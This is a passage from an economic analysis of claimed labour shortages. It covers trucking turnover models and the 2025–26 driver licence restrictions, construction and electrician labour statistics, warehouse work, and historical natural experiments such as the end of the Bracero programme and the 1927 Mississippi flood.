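| Private fleets | 15.0% | 2005–2022 |

All these people drive heavy trucks, many of them over long distances, and they come from the same ageing population, so the same demographic trends ought to affect all their employers. Costello himself gave the obvious explanation in ATA's 2019 report, writing that less-than-truckload and private-fleet drivers generally earn more and get home more often. A truckload driver goes wherever the next load is, works irregular hours and earns by the mile, so a delay at a warehouse costs the driver money. In one carrier's training programme, only 35% of new drivers completed the year of work that would have made their training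 free.

Recessions reduce turnover but don't end it. In early 2010, at the bottom of the slump, blue-collar jobs were very scarce, yet large truckload firms still had a turnover rate of 39%. By the spring of 2012 it was back at 106%. *The Trump administration has removed 33,000 truck drivers from roads* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives an average of 48% for the sector in 2024 and attributes it to ATA's research arm. The freight market was weak that year, and the figure may cover a different set of firms.

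A manager who has to replace nearly the whole workforce every year will feel that drivers are scarce. Burks and colleagues think this impression is the main source of claims of a shortage. It does not explain why firms put up with such high turnover for forty years.

### When high turnover is the cheapest choice

Competition is a major reason trucking firms find it hard to raise drivers' pay. Someone who already owns a truck can set up as a carrier in two or three months for $5,000 to $10,000. Firms with one truck survive alongside firms with thousands, and customers choose mostly on price. Labour makes up about 40% of the cost of running a truck, so a firm that pays more than its rivals has to save the money elsewhere.

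Burks and colleagues turn this into a small mathematical model. A carrier has a fixed number of loads to move, and it chooses how hard to work its trucks and how much to pay for each load. The symbols are:

- ρ, the loads that each truck carries in a period, which is also the number each driver handles
- W, the driver's pay per load
- P_K, the cost of one truck for the period
- P_T, the cost of training one new driver
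- λ, the number of drivers per truck, normally 1
- β, how readily drivers quit when their workload is wrong for them
- φ, the quit rate, or the share of drivers who leave in a period

A driver who handles n loads earns Wn and gives up time at home, which the model values at n². Wn − n² is largest when n = W/2, so that is the workload the driver would choose. With fewer loads the pay is too low, and with more there is too little time at home. Drivers quit at a rate that grows with the square of the distance from this ideal:

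φ = β(ρ − W/2)²

Each load requires 1/ρ trucks and λ/ρ drivers. If the carrier pays wages only on loads that have a driver, its cost per load is

P_K/ρ + λW + λP_Tφ/ρ

The three terms are the truck, the pay and the training of replacements. Raising pay brings the driver's ideal workload closer to the actual one and saves on training. The carrier should stop raising it when the last increase costs as much as it saves, which happens when ρ − W/2 = ρ/(βP_T). Putting that back into the cost and choosing the cheapest ρ gives

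ρ² = βP_KP_T ÷ [λ(2βP_T − 1)]

and therefore

φ = P_K ÷ [(2βP_T − 1)λP_T]

The solution makes sense only when βP_T is above 1, since pay would otherwise be zero or negative. The quit rate is then zero only if trucks are free or training is infinitely expensive. In all other cases, a carrier does best by accepting that some drivers will quit. The quit rate falls as training gets more expensive and rises as trucks get more expensive, because expensive trucks make it worthwhile to keep each truck moving and its driver away from home.

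The table below shows the model's results for 1,000 loads. The starting values are β = 1, P_T = 2, P_K = 3 and λ = 1, in arbitrary units, and each of the last three rows changes one of them. In the first row, the carrier pays enough that no one quits.

| Case | Loads per driver | Pay per load | Quit rate | Trucks | Drivers | Trainees | Cost per load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody quits | 1.22 | 2.45 | 0 | 816 | 816 | 0 | 4.90 |
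| Cheapest choice | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.50 | 707 | 707 | 354 | 4.24 |
| Training costs a quarter less (P_T = 1.5) | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 667 | 667 | 667 | 4.00 |
| Drivers mind the job less (β = 0.75) | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 667 | 667 | 500 | 4.00 |
| Half a driver per truck (λ = 0.5) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 500 | 250 | 250 | 3.00 |

Keeping every driver costs this carrier 15% more than losing half of them each period. If its rivals choose the cheaper option, it can't match their prices.

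In the model, some popular remedies for the shortage make turnover worse. If truck simulators make training cheaper, the carrier has less reason to keep its drivers, so it cuts pay and trains nearly twice as many replacements. Costello has suggested that driver-assistance technology might relieve the shortage by making the job less stressful. In the model this lowers β, and the carrier works its more tolerant drivers harder for less pay. Burks and colleagues expect the same from ATA's proposal to let drivers under 21 cross state lines, since its supporters hope younger people will mind nights away from home less.

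The last row represents partial automation, such as a truck that drives itself along stretches of motorway while the driver rests. Halving the number of drivers per truck doubles the quit rate, from 0.5 to 1. Working a truck harder saves as much on the truck as before, but the carrier has half as many drivers per truck to pay and replace. It therefore raises the workload from 1.41 loads to 2. It also raises pay per load, which lifts the driver's ideal workload from 0.71 to 1. The gap between ideal and actual workload still widens from 0.71 to 1, so its square doubles.

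Even so, the carrier needs fewer trainees. It employs 250 drivers instead of 707, because it has fewer trucks and half as many drivers per truck. All 250 quit in a period, compared with half of the 707 before, so the carrier has to replace 250 drivers instead of 354. It would have automated much of the work and would still say publicly that it could not keep its drivers.

The result depends on some strong assumptions. Quitting in the model depends only on how far a driver's workload is from the ideal, so drivers in the last row quit twice as often even though each driver's total pay doubles from 2 to 4. A real driver with twice the income might well stay. The model also fixes the amount of freight, although a 29% fall in cost would surely increase it and save some driving jobs. And if machines took over the long routes completely, the remaining drivers might work locally and sleep at home,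 which the model doesn't account for.

The one real test of the opposite strategy was at J.B. Hunt, among the largest truckload carriers. In February 1997 it raised starting pay by 35%, closed its school for beginners and hired only experienced drivers. Turnover and crashes both fell by half. In March 2002 the company cut starting pay back to near its old level. Burks and colleagues conclude that the high-pay strategy was less profitable, which fits their model. But Hunt was also shifting its business during those years towards containers that travel mostly by rail, and it kept the higher pay for five years, a long time to keep a policy that loses money. The episode is stronger evidence that higher pay reduces turnover than that low pay is always cheaper.

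### The supply shock of 2025–26

All of this research covers a market that people could enter freely. Burks and Monaco noted in 2018 that a lasting shortage would need an unusual cause, such as a regulation that kept workers out, and the federal government has since introduced several regulations of that kind.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered stricter enforcement of an old rule that commercial drivers must be able to speak English and read road signs. A driver who fails a roadside check now receives an out-of-service order. Rogelberg reports that inspectors had removed more than 33,000 drivers from the road in this way by December 2026. The carrier can keep the driver on its payroll, and the driver can return once the violation is resolved, so this cumulative total overstates the number of drivers missing on any given day, perhaps by a lot.

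Restrictions on "non-domiciled" licences could matter more. States issue these to certain foreign nationals living in the United States, including refugees and people with asylum. *Freight recovery could be longest in history* (Cannon, 2026) reports that new federal rules would disqualify about 194,000 holders, or 97% of the total, over several years. That is nearly a tenth of the number of employed heavy-truck drivers in the country, although some holders may not be driving heavy trucks. By May 2026, federal pressure had led states to revoke more than 28,000 licences, according to *Trump admin dealt legal blow over immigrant truckers* (Rahman, 2026).

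The courts may slow this down. The Transportation Department decided to withhold nearly $74 million in highway money from New York after the state refused to revoke nearly 33,000 immigrant drivers' licences, according to Associated Press' *Appeals court says US wrongly withheld highway funds to NY* (2026). On 13 November 2026 a federal appeals court sided with New York, holding that officials had tried to enforce a requirement that was not in the regulations at the time. The ruling protects the state's money but leaves the newer restrictions in place. A different appeals court heard a challenge to those restrictions in September, and its judges questioned whether the department had justified them on safety grounds, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Feds On Immigrant Truck Driver Restrictions*.

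Freight prices have risen sharply. Cannon gives figures for the second quarter of 2026:

| Measure | Second quarter of 2026 | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Spot rate per mile | $3.02 | +41.1% |
| Contract rate per mile | $3.06 | +20.9% |
| Freight shipments | | −2.8% |
| Shippers' spending | | +28.1% |

When customers want more trucking, prices and shipments usually rise together, as they did in 2021. This time prices rose while shipments fell, as happens when supply contracts. In *Why This Trucking Recovery Is Different* (Lockridge, 2026), Costello called the cycle "all supply driven" and said truckload volumes were flat and about 8.6% below their 2022 peak. The pattern was strongest in the Southwest, where shipments fell 20.2% over the year and spending rose 39.9%. Analysts attributed this to enforcement near the Mexican border.

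Diesel is another reason for the higher rates. Fuel cost an average of 75 cents a mile in the same quarter. Spot rates had risen by about 88 cents a mile in a year, which is more than the entire cost of fuel, so fuel could not account for the whole increase. It could account for all of the 53-cent rise in contract rates only if it had cost about 22 cents a mile a year earlier, which is implausibly low. Expensive fuel also reduces supply, because it hurts small carriers most and drives some of them out of business, as FleetOwner's *What a supply chain 'Forged in Disruption' will mean for trucking* notes.

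Trucks were also leaving the market because carriers had been failing since 2022 in a long freight recession. In *Trucking Gained in Q1 as Supply Tightened, Costello Says*, Costello told Transport Topics that supply had been shrinking for years before the new rules reduced it further. The timing of the rate increases also suggests that the language orders were not the main cause. In November 2025, seven months after the president's order, U.S. Bank found both spot and contract rates less than 1% higher than a year earlier. The large increases came later, when the licence restrictions were also taking effect and more carriers had left the market. Nobody has yet properly separated the effects of these causes. Spot rates have stayed high since, and an index that Rogelberg quotes reached $3.77 a mile in early December 2026, up 37% on the year.

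### What employers did about it

In October 2025, the driver shortage had dropped off the annual list of the trucking industry's top concerns, according to Fleet Maintenance's *ATRI Top Concerns*. *Driver shortage and turnover outpace economic concerns in 2026 Carrier Survey* (Guthrie, 2026) reports that a year later fleets were again worried about driver shortage and turnover, more than about the economy. One of the two firms behind the survey, Conversion Interactive Agency, sells recruitment advertising to carriers. Complaints of a shortage closely follow the freight cycle, which would be unexpected if an ageing population were the cause.

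Carriers have responded first by spending more on drivers. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Nussbaum, Roehl Announce Second Driver Pay Increase This Year* (2026) describes a run of large pay rises across the industry. *Shaver: Driver pay changes hit a four-year high* (2026) reports that changes to driver pay were at a four-year high by November, but that wage growth was uneven. FleetOwner's *Werner CEO: Recruiting spending to remain high into ’27* (2026) reports that Werner, another large carrier, expects its recruiting costs to stay high into 2027. These announcements are weaker evidence than a wage series, since carriers have more reason to advertise pay rises than freezes. But they fit the theory that employers who lose workers bid for the ones who remain.

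Not all of this spending will produce more drivers. Roehl now offers experienced drivers who join it $10,000, paid in instalments tied to mileage, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Roehl Offers Truck Drivers $10,000 Retention Incentive* (2026). An experienced driver who accepts usually leaves a vacancy at another fleet. For the total to grow, pay has to attract people from outside trucking, and they now have fewer registered schools to train at. Cannon reports that regilators have struck nearly 10,000 driving schools off the federal register and shut down 550 that they considered fraudulent. The loss may be small if most of those schools were inactive or selling certificates, but if many were really training people, the supply of drivers will respond to higher pay more slowly than in 2014 or 2021.

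Jim Filter, chief executive of the carrier Schneider, expects capacity to stay tight. He told Cannon that about a third of the non-domiciled drivers had yet to leave and that capacity would recover more slowly than it did after the pandemic. He stopped short of calling it a shortage, preferring "driver constrained". Schneider benefits from high rates, so his forecast deserves some caution. There were already signs of easing in August, when carriers turned down 13.6% of the loads contract customers offered them, a lower share than before.

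By the ordinary definition, trucking does appear to have a labour shortage in 2026, and the evidence is stronger than it was for the industry's earlier claims. Employers lost workers who had been willing to drive at the going wage, and pay began to rise. The shortage is still a poor basis for buying equipment that takes years to pay off. A court could restore many of the licences, a later administration could relax the rules, and higher pay could bring in citizens to replace the drivers who left. Some customers have already switched to sending freight partly by rail, and the volume of such freight was about 6% higher in August than a year before.

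### Other countries

The International Road Transport Union, which represents hauliers worldwide, reported in 2023 that more than three million truck-driving jobs, about 7% of the total, were unfilled in the 36 countries it studied. A count of unfilled jobs is easier to interpret than ATA's gap between actual and optimal numbers, but its meaning depends on how often drivers leave. In the earlier example of a 100-driver fleet, turnover of 90% alone left about 5% of seats empty, while turnover of 15% would leave less than 1% empty. A 7% vacancy rate would therefore be strong evidence of a shortage in a country where drivers tend to stay with their employers, but fairly weak evidence in American long-distance truckload haulage.

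## Labour statistics on skilled trades and warehouse work

The case for a lasting shortage is stronger for electricians and plumbers than for truck drivers, because electricians and plumbers need years of training. It is weakest for warehouse workers, who learn the job in a month or less.

### Vacancies in construction

The official vacancy survey sorts jobs by industry, so nobody can look up the number of unfilled jobs for electricians. A post at an electrical contractor counts under construction, together with posts for labourers, estimators and receptionists. A post for an electrician in a car factory counts under manufacturing. BLS's *Job openings levels and rates by industry and region, seasonally adjusted* has these figures for September 2026:

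| Industry | Unfilled jobs | Vacancy rate | Rate a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health care and social assistance | 1,479,000 | 5.8% | 5.7% |
| Professional and business services | 1,310,000 | 5.5% | 5.4% |
| Transport, warehousing and utilities | 360,000 | 4.8% | 4.1% |
| All industries | 7,523,000 | 4.5% | 4.3% |
| Finance and insurance | 289,000 | 4.2% | 3.7% |
| Construction | 298,000 | 3.4% | 2.4% |

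By the end of October, construction job openings had dropped to 259,000, or 3% of jobs, compared with 4.6% for the whole economy, according to *Construction’s labor market turnover sped up in October* (Phillips, 2026). Contractors fill many jobs quickly through unions and personal contacts, so their rate is normally low and the trend is more informative. October's count was 32% higher than a year earlier.

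Even that rise may be noise. According to BLS's *Job openings estimated rate and level changes*, construction openings had to change by at least 91,000 between April and May 2026 for the change to be statistically significant. October's monthly fall was about 51,000. For the year to May, the threshold was 86,000, and BLS found that construction's rise of 87,000 only just passed. October's rise over the year was about 63,000.

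These figures are hard to reconcile with some of the industry's claims. In *Google data center lead says ‘hundreds of thousands’ of skilled trade jobs*, Fore (2026) quotes a Google manager who described hundreds of thousands of trade jobs as "just waiting to be filled". Construction had fewer than 300,000 openings of all kinds that month, so the claim could be true only if most of them were for skilled trades, or if factories and other employers had many more.

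Unemployment in construction was also fairly low in October, at 3.6% against 4.1% across all industries, according to Contractor's *Construction Employment Dips by 3,000 in October* (2026). In a workforce of about 8.4 million employees, that suggests roughly 310,000 people were looking for work, slightly more than the number of vacancies. But those people do not necessarily practise the trades that employers need or live near the vacancies.

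Contractors also laid off only 99,000 people in August, the fewest in any month since the series began in December 2000, according to Glass Magazine's *Construction Layoffs Fall to All-Time Low in August* (2026). Job openings fell in the same month. Anirban Basu, chief economist of the trade association Associated Builders and Contractors, attributes this combination to weak house building alongside a data-centre boom that has made certain skilled workers scarce. His explanation is plausible, and an industry-wide average would hide the difference between the two sectors.

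The wider US labour market had stalled by November 2026, when payrolls fell by 6,000 against a forecast gain of 90,000 (Lichtenberg, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, 2026). Yet openings had risen to 7.7 million in October (ABC News, *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October*, 2026). Some employers may have been advertising without much urgency to hire, so the rise in vacancies is weaker evidence of a shortage than it would be in a boom. Nonresidential specialty trade contractors, which wire and plumb offices, factories and data centres, still added 8,800 jobs in November.

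### Pay and departures

In May 2025 the median electrician earned $63,190, according to BLS's *Electricians*, and the median plumber or pipefitter earned $63,800, according to BLS's *Plumbers, Pipefitters, and Steamfitters*. Both are about a quarter above the median for all occupations. The median welder earned $53,750, 5% above the all-occupation median, and the median construction labourer earned $46,680, 8% below it.

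Electricians have long earned more than most workers, so the test is again whether their pay has risen faster than other people's. Earlier editions of the same official guide allow a comparison with May 2019:

| Occupation | Median pay, May 2019 | Median pay, May 2025 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricians | $56,180 | $63,190 | 12% |
| Plumbers and pipefitters | $55,160 | $63,800 | 16% |
| All occupations | $39,810 | $50,980 | 28% |

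Consumer prices rose by about a quarter over those six years, so the median electrician and the median plumber both lost purchasing power. Electricians went from earning 41% more than the median worker to earning 24% more. A severe national shortage throughout the period should have had the opposite effect.

The figures have some weaknesses that favour the employers' case. Apprentices count as members of the trade, so a large intake of trainees pulls the median down. The survey pools several years of responses, so a boom shows up slowly. And the median for all occupations rose partly because the lowest-paid workers got unusually large rises after the pandemic. These problems could explain some of the gap, and a shortage that began in late 2025 would hardly appear in the data. Even so, the figures make it harder to believe that electricians have been desperately scarce since 2019.

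Contractors may also be losing electricians to better-paying employers, and some who can't fill jobs may be offering too little. Electricians' median pay was $61,570 at electrical contractors, which employ two-thirds of them, compared with $74,550 in manufacturing and $79,820 in government outside schools and hospitals.

Employers most often cite retirement as the cause of labour shortages. BLS projects 72,700 openings a year for electricians between 2025 and 2035. Growth accounts for about 7,600 of these, and the remaining 65,000 or so come from electricians leaving the trade. That means nearly 8% of the present workforce would leave each year, compared with about 7.5% for plumbers and nearly 13% for hand labourers and material movers.

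About a fifth of electricians are over 55, according to Basu's analysis in Construction Executive's *Construction Industry Must Attract 349,000 Workers in 2026 Despite Macroeconomic Headwinds* (2026). If all of these roughly 164,000 people retired over the next ten years, they would make up about a quarter of the expected departures. Some younger electricians will also reach retirement in that time, but many of the other leavers will be changing occupation, and better pay or conditions might keep them. The share of electricians over 55 is not unusually high, since a little under a quarter of all American workers are 55 or older.

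### The forecast of 349,000 missing workers

Construction, like trucking, has industry estimates of its labour needs. In January 2026, the trade association Associated Builders and Contractors forecast that construction would need to attract 349,000 "net new workers" that year and 456,000 in 2027. Fortune reported the forecast within weeks (Ma, 2026).

The association keeps the full model private but has described how it works. The analysts start with inflation-adjusted forecasts of construction spending. They convert each extra $1 billion into about 3,450 jobs, based on the past relationship between spending and employment. Then they factor in current job openings, industry unemployment and expected retirements.

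The estimated need for workers depends heavily on the spending forecast. Americans spend somewhat more than $2 trillion a year on construction, so an error of one percentage point amounts to at least $20 billion, or 69,000 workers. The association's revisions have been larger. In January 2025 it put the need for 2026 at 499,000, according to FloorDaily's *Construction Industry Needs 439,000 New Workers in 2025* (2025). A year later it cut that number by 150,000, equivalent to about $43 billion less spending if nothing else in the model changed. The forecasts for 2023 and 2024 were each above 500,000, according to Construction Owners' *Construction Worker Demand Falls to 350,000 in 2026* (2026).

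Most of the 349,000 would replace people who retire, so "net new" is a confusing label. In *Employment Projections* (2026), BLS expects construction to gain 410,700 jobs over the decade to 2035, or about 41,000 a year. Both numbers could be right, because the first is a measure of recruits and the second is a measure of job growth. But reading 349,000 as the number of additional jobs would imply that the industry is growing several times faster than BLS expects.

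A recruitment target is also different from a shortage. The association estimated that builders needed 439,000 new workers in 2025. Vacancies fell to 213,000 by the end of October, one of the lowest sustained levels since before the post-pandemic spike, according to ENR. They should have risen if builders had fallen far short of the target while demand held up. Either the industry found enough people or it had less work than expected, and the weak spending forecasts for 2026 suggest that lower demand was at least part of the reason.

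The list of inputs omits pay, as did the definition of the "optimal number" of truck drivers. When interpreting the result, however, Basu expects labour costs to rise if too few workers come forward. In the theory set out earlier, that rise closes the gap. He is more convincing on particular trades and places, singling out electricians who can do precision wiring for data centres, and regions with very large projects such as semiconductor plants.

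### Apprenticeships and licences

Most electricians and plumbers train through an apprenticeship of four or five years. Each year includes about 2,000 hours of paid work as well as classes in subjects such as blueprint reading, mathematics and safety codes.

This training can prolong a shortage. In an invented example, a region has 1,000 qualified electricians, and each year 80 leave and 80 apprentices finish a five-year programme. Demand then jumps to 1,100 electricians, and contractors immediately start taking on 120 apprentices a year.

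| End of year | Qualified electricians | Wanted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |
| 5 | 1,040 | 1,100 | 60 |
| 6 | 1,080 | 1,100 | 20 |
| 7 | 1,120 | 1,100 | −20 |

The shortage lasts nearly seven years even though everyone reacts at once, and it may then turn into a surplus. If contractors go back to 80 apprentices at the start of year 8, four of the larger groups are still in training, and by the end of year 11 the region has 1,280 electricians for 1,100 jobs. Contractors who remember the last surplus have good reason to train too few people during the next boom. Truck drivers qualify in six or seven weeks, so a comparable gap in trucking could close within a season.

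The example overstates the delay. Apprentices do useful work while they train, qualified electricians can work overtime, and some will move in from other regions. Workers with experience from the armed forces or building sites may also qualify for a shorter apprenticeship. For a shortage to last for decades, demand would have to keep exceeding supply, and BLS expects the number of electricians to grow by only 9% in ten years, or less than 1% a year, compared with 3% over the decade for all occupations.

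Licensing makes the training time a legal minimum. Most states license electricians and plumbers, and they often require plumbers to have two to five years of experience and pass an exam before working independently. Even a contractor who doubled the pay could not put a newcomer in charge of a job. Because each state runs its own system, qualified workers may need a new licence to work in another state. Licensing also makes high pay a less reliable sign of a shortage. It tends to keep pay high by limiting entry, so part of the electricians' pay premium may be unrelated to any current shortage.

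Other building workers face lower barriers to entry. Most states do not license welders, and a basic course can take months, although high-pressure pipework demands much more skill. BLS says construction labourers learn on the job, and it projects 137,000 openings a year for them and their helpers. A lasting shortage of labourers would therefore need a cause other than training, such as low pay or a fall in immigration. Basu reports that the number of undocumented workers entering the country fell sharply in 2025, but he says it is unclear how many of those already working had left.

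### Data centres

AI is one reason electricians may be getting scarcer. Data-centre construction was up 46% on the year in August 2026, even as job openings across construction fell, according to *Data Center Boom Helps Offset Softer Construction Hiring* (2026), from NAHB, the home builders' association.

Goldman Sachs economists estimated at the start of December that construction jobs exposed to data centres had risen by 319,000 since 2022, relative to the broader trend in construction employment. In June they had estimated 212,000. The estimate depends on what the economists assume would have happened without the data-centre boom, and Lichtenberg points out that it is not a headcount. Some of the workers probably came from house building, where demand was weak. The estimate covers all building workers. If one in ten were an electrician, the boom would have absorbed about 32,000 electricians,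 or 4% of the trade. BLS expects the number of electricians to grow by 75,900 over ten years.

Much of this work ends when the building is finished. An apprentice who starts in 2026 because of the boom will qualify in 2030 or 2031, when the industry may be building far fewer data centres or far more. Demand for workers on the power grid should last longer. BLS expects rising electricity use, partly from AI, to require new infrastructure and upgrades to the national network, and it projects faster job growth in utilities than in any other major sector.

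Reports about data-centre projects often mention six-figure pay for electricians. BLS does not publish a wage for electricians on these projects, but across the whole trade only the best-paid tenth earned more than $108,510 in May 2025. That figure excludes overtime, which is common on construction sites. The median electrician earns $30.38 an hour. At that wage, a 60-hour week with time and a half after 40 hours pays about $2,127, or $102,000 over 48 weeks. A six-figure income can therefore come from long hours at an ordinary wage. Long hours suggest that the contractor lacks people, but a higher hourly rate would be better evidence, because it is what draws newcomers into the trade.

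More young people seem to be entering the trades. Enrolment at American community colleges that focus on vocational courses rose 16% in 2023, according to the National Student Clearinghouse, and enrolment on construction courses rose faster. Graduates of technical schools usually get credit towards an apprenticeship, but many who enrolled in 2023 will not be fully qualified before 2027 or 2028. By January 2025 Basu was describing the construction workforce as younger and more plentiful than a few years before. This fits the slow growth in electricians' median pay, since trainees earn less. It also means some of the workers forecasters count as missing are already in training.

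### Warehouse work

Some new warehouse workers need only a few days of instruction. A warehouse that raises its pay and attracts applicants can have them at work within weeks.

The official categories exaggerate the labour shortage in warehouses. Hand labourers and material movers, the group with 904,200 openings a year, include 419,500 people who clean vehicles and equipment and 156,400 refuse collectors. Retailers employ 35% of the group, many of them to fill supermarket shelves or bag groceries. Transport and warehousing firms employ only 22%, or about 1.5 million people. If those workers leave at the same rate as the rest, they account for about 200,000 of the openings. The true number is higher because some warehouses belong to retailers and wholesalers, but a count of the whole group is a poor measure of demand for warehouse robots.

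In 2024 Agility's chief executive claimed that 1.1 million warehouse jobs were unfilled. As a rough check, the vacancy survey for September 2026 shows 360,000 openings in transport, warehousing and utilities, including jobs for truck drivers, pilots and power-station staff. Adding every opening in retail and wholesale brings the total to 1.28 million, and warehouse jobs would have to make up nearly all of these to reach her figure.

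The sector's vacancy rate of 4.8% was close to the national average. Turnover of nearly 90% a year could produce such a rate even with plenty of applicants, as in the earlier trucking fleet example. The official figures group warehouses with airlines and power companies, so they cannot show how much of the 4.8% comes from turnover.

Pay is the most likely reason some warehouses struggle to recruit. People who move goods by hand earn a median of $44,710 in transport and warehousing, compared with $36,090 in retail, so specialist warehouse operators can draw workers from shops. They have more trouble competing with building sites, where labourers also learn on the job and earn a median of $46,680. Delivery drivers earn $43,950, slightly less than the warehouse workers, but spend much of the day outside the warehouse.

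BLS reports that hand labourers and freight movers have some of the highest rates of injury and illness of all occupations, and typical problems include sprains, strains and overexertion. The work is repetitive and physically demanding. An employer who sets a faster pace gets more boxes moved per hour but will probably lose more people to injury and exhaustion and have to replace them. The national statistics do not record pace, so they cannot prove this link, but it would explain how a warehouse can be permanently short of staff in a town where many people could do the job. The firm could slow the work, raise pay or buy a machine, though people who cite a labour shortage usually mention only the machine.

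BLS expects automation to reduce some of these jobs, but scarcity does not explain which ones. It projects that by 2035 employment will fall by 5% for hand packers and by 13% for people who feed machines, because equipment can increasingly do their tasks. Stockers and order fillers earn only about $1,000 a year more than packers, yet BLS expects their number to grow by 9% as online orders increase. If low pay and recruitment trouble determined which jobs were automated, employment of packers and stockers should move in the same direction.

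### Japan's count by occupation

Japan's labour ministry counts openings and applicants by occupation at public employment offices, figures that the United States lacks. In 2024 there were about five openings for every applicant in construction and mining jobs, compared with about 1.25 for all jobs. In carrying, cleaning and packing, the group closest to warehouse work, there were fewer openings than applicants.

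Hard-to-fill posts may be over-represented because the offices handle only part of the market and employers with attractive jobs often recruit elsewhere. But that bias would also affect packing jobs, so it is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Japan's construction workforce is also ageing, as American employers say theirs is. More than a third of Japanese construction workers are 55 or older, so a long shortage there is much easier to predict than one that depends on a data-centre boom.

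## Natural experiments: what employers did when workers became scarce

Figures like Japan's can show that builders are short of workers, but not whether the shortage leads them to automate. Better evidence comes from a few natural experiments, such as the end of a guest-worker scheme, a flood or a change in immigration law. Most of these events affected farms or factories, and the workers involved mostly did low-paid manual jobs.

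### When a machine was already on sale

From 1942 to 1964, agreements between the United States and Mexico allowed American employers, mostly farmers, to hire Mexican labourers known as braceros for a season at a time. At its height, the Bracero programme supplied nearly half a million workers a year. The US government made braceros more expensive to hire from March 1962 and ended the programme at the close of 1964, aiming to raise the pay and employment of American farm workers.

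The Labor Secretary declared success because farm wages had risen nationwide in 1965. In *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017) examine whether wages rose more in the states that had lost braceros. In six states, including California and Texas, braceros made up more than a fifth of seasonal farm workers in 1955, with a state average of about a third. Other states had few or none. After 1964, real farm wages grew more slowly in the six states than in states that had never used braceros, although the difference could be due to chance. Farmers in the six states also did not increase their hiring of American seasonal workers relative to farmers elsewhere.

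Clemens and colleagues also calculate that a 30% loss of workers would have raised wages by about 12% if farmers had changed nothing. If farmers had bought more equipment but kept the same methods and crops, wages would have risen by about 3%. The wage data are inconsistent with both predictions.

Growers mechanised where they could. The tomato harvest employed more braceros than any other activity. Machines that roughly doubled each harvest worker's output had been on sale since the late 1950s, but few growers used them. California's growers switched to them in large numbers as soon as the programme ended, while growers in Ohio, where its end had almost no effect on the labour supply, did not. Cotton growers in the affected states also moved faster to mechanical picking, though machines already picked 78% of the main American cotton crop by 1964. Sugar-beet growers mechanised more of their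 thinning and weeding.

No comparable machine existed for asparagus, strawberries, lettuce, celery or pickling cucumbers. Output of these crops in the affected states fell relative to other states and stayed lower for years. Lettuce growers saved some labour by cutting less selectively and packing with more machinery, but not enough to maintain output.

A hypothetical example shows how so many workers could leave without pushing up pay. Suppose a district grows tomatoes on 1,000 acres. Picking by hand takes one worker for every two acres, and picking by machine takes one for every four. The machine costs $100 an acre each season and saves a quarter of a worker per acre, so the two methods cost the same when a worker earns $400 a season.

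| Workers in the district | Acres picked by hand | Acres picked by machine | Pay per season |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 600 | 400 | $400 |
| 300 | 200 | 800 | $400 |
| 250 | 0 | 1,000 | $400 or more |

As long as growers use both methods, any grower who would have to pay more than $400 will switch another field to the machine. Pay starts to rise only when there are no hand-picked fields left. Flat wages are therefore weaker evidence against a shortage when a machine is available at about the same cost as a worker. This doesn't support the trucking industry's older claims of a shortage, because hauliers couldn't buy driverless trucks when drivers' pay was lagging behind house builders' pay.

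The evidence on wages is stronger than the evidence on machines. Wage records cover the whole country, but records of tomato harvesters cover only two states, and the records for sugar beet include only one year after the programme ended. Clemens and colleagues accept that new machines and changes of crop may not be the full explanation. They do find good evidence against one obvious alternative, that the same workers stayed on illegally. In 1964, 179,298 braceros left Mexico and 179,535 went back. Arrests of Mexicans by the US Border Patrol barely rose in the next few years.

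Landowners in the Mississippi valley took much longer to respond to a loss of workers. In 1927 the levees on the lower river broke in 145 places, flooding 26,000 square miles. White planters there depended on Black labourers and sharecroppers, and used restrictive laws and the threat of violence to keep them. After the flood, the Red Cross housed many Black families in camps that planters effectively controlled. Guards beat people who tried to leave. Many families went north or elsewhere as soon as they could.

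*When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2013) compares flooded counties with others in the same states, 163 in all. Between 1920 and 1930 the Black share of the population fell by 14% in flooded counties relative to the others, and the gap lasted until at least 1970. Landowners in flooded counties had replaced their lost equipment by 1930. By 1940 they had substantially more than landowners elsewhere, and the difference kept growing. The flood's estimated effect on tractors rose from 0.04 extra per farm in 1940 to 0.17 in 1954.

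One objection is that the flood destroyed old equipment, so farmers may simply have replaced it with newer models. Hornbeck and Naidu reply that this would have produced an immediate jump that faded as other farmers renewed their equipment, whereas the gap opened late and widened. They also found no similar change in counties near other large southern rivers that did not flood. The long delay is a bigger problem, because a lot else happened to southern farming between 1927 and 1954, including the Depression, the New Deal and the arrival of the mechanical cotton picker, and the study can control for only some of it.

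The total population of the flooded counties hardly changed, because the number of white residents rose as Black residents left. Planters had therefore lost cheap labour more than labour in general. They complained bitterly of a shortage, but the people who left were escaping conditions that workers with a free choice would not have accepted. Mechanising did not obviously make the planters richer. Their land did not immediately rise substantially in value, and they had done all they could to keep their workers.

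### When someone had to invent the machine

San (2021), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, uses the end of the Bracero programme to study invention. San compares 16 crops whose reliance on foreign workers in 1964 ranged widely, from 2% of seasonal labour in tobacco to 55% in lettuce. A computer search of patent texts matched 2,563 American patents for harvesting and mowing, from 1948 to 1985, to the crops they mentioned.

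After the programme ended, inventors produced 3.3% more harvesting patents per year for each extra percentage point of foreign labour that a crop had used. On that estimate, a crop 20 points more dependent on foreign labour than another would see its patents nearly double relative to the other crop's. The average crop had only about four such patents a year before 1965. Weighting each patent by how often later patents cited it reduces the 3.3% effect to 2.3%.

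San found a clear rise in patents for harvesting, which took about half of all the labour in these crops, but no statistically clear change for cultivation (about a quarter of the labour) or soil preparation (about 15%). This roughly fits Acemoglu's condition if harvesting inventions were the most likely to replace workers.

With only 16 crops, a few unusual ones could affect the result. Crops that used many Mexican workers might have been due for mechanisation anyway. San checks this by using each crop's distance from Mexico to predict its reliance on foreign workers, and gets a larger effect. The raw patent counts give little sign that inventors merely moved from one crop to another, because crops with few foreign workers had about as many patents after 1965 as before.

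Inventors can respond to a labour shortage with patents long before growers have a machine that works in the field. Lettuce had the highest share of foreign labour and so belonged to the group of crops in which patenting jumped, but Clemens and colleagues found a lasting fall in lettuce output in the affected states.

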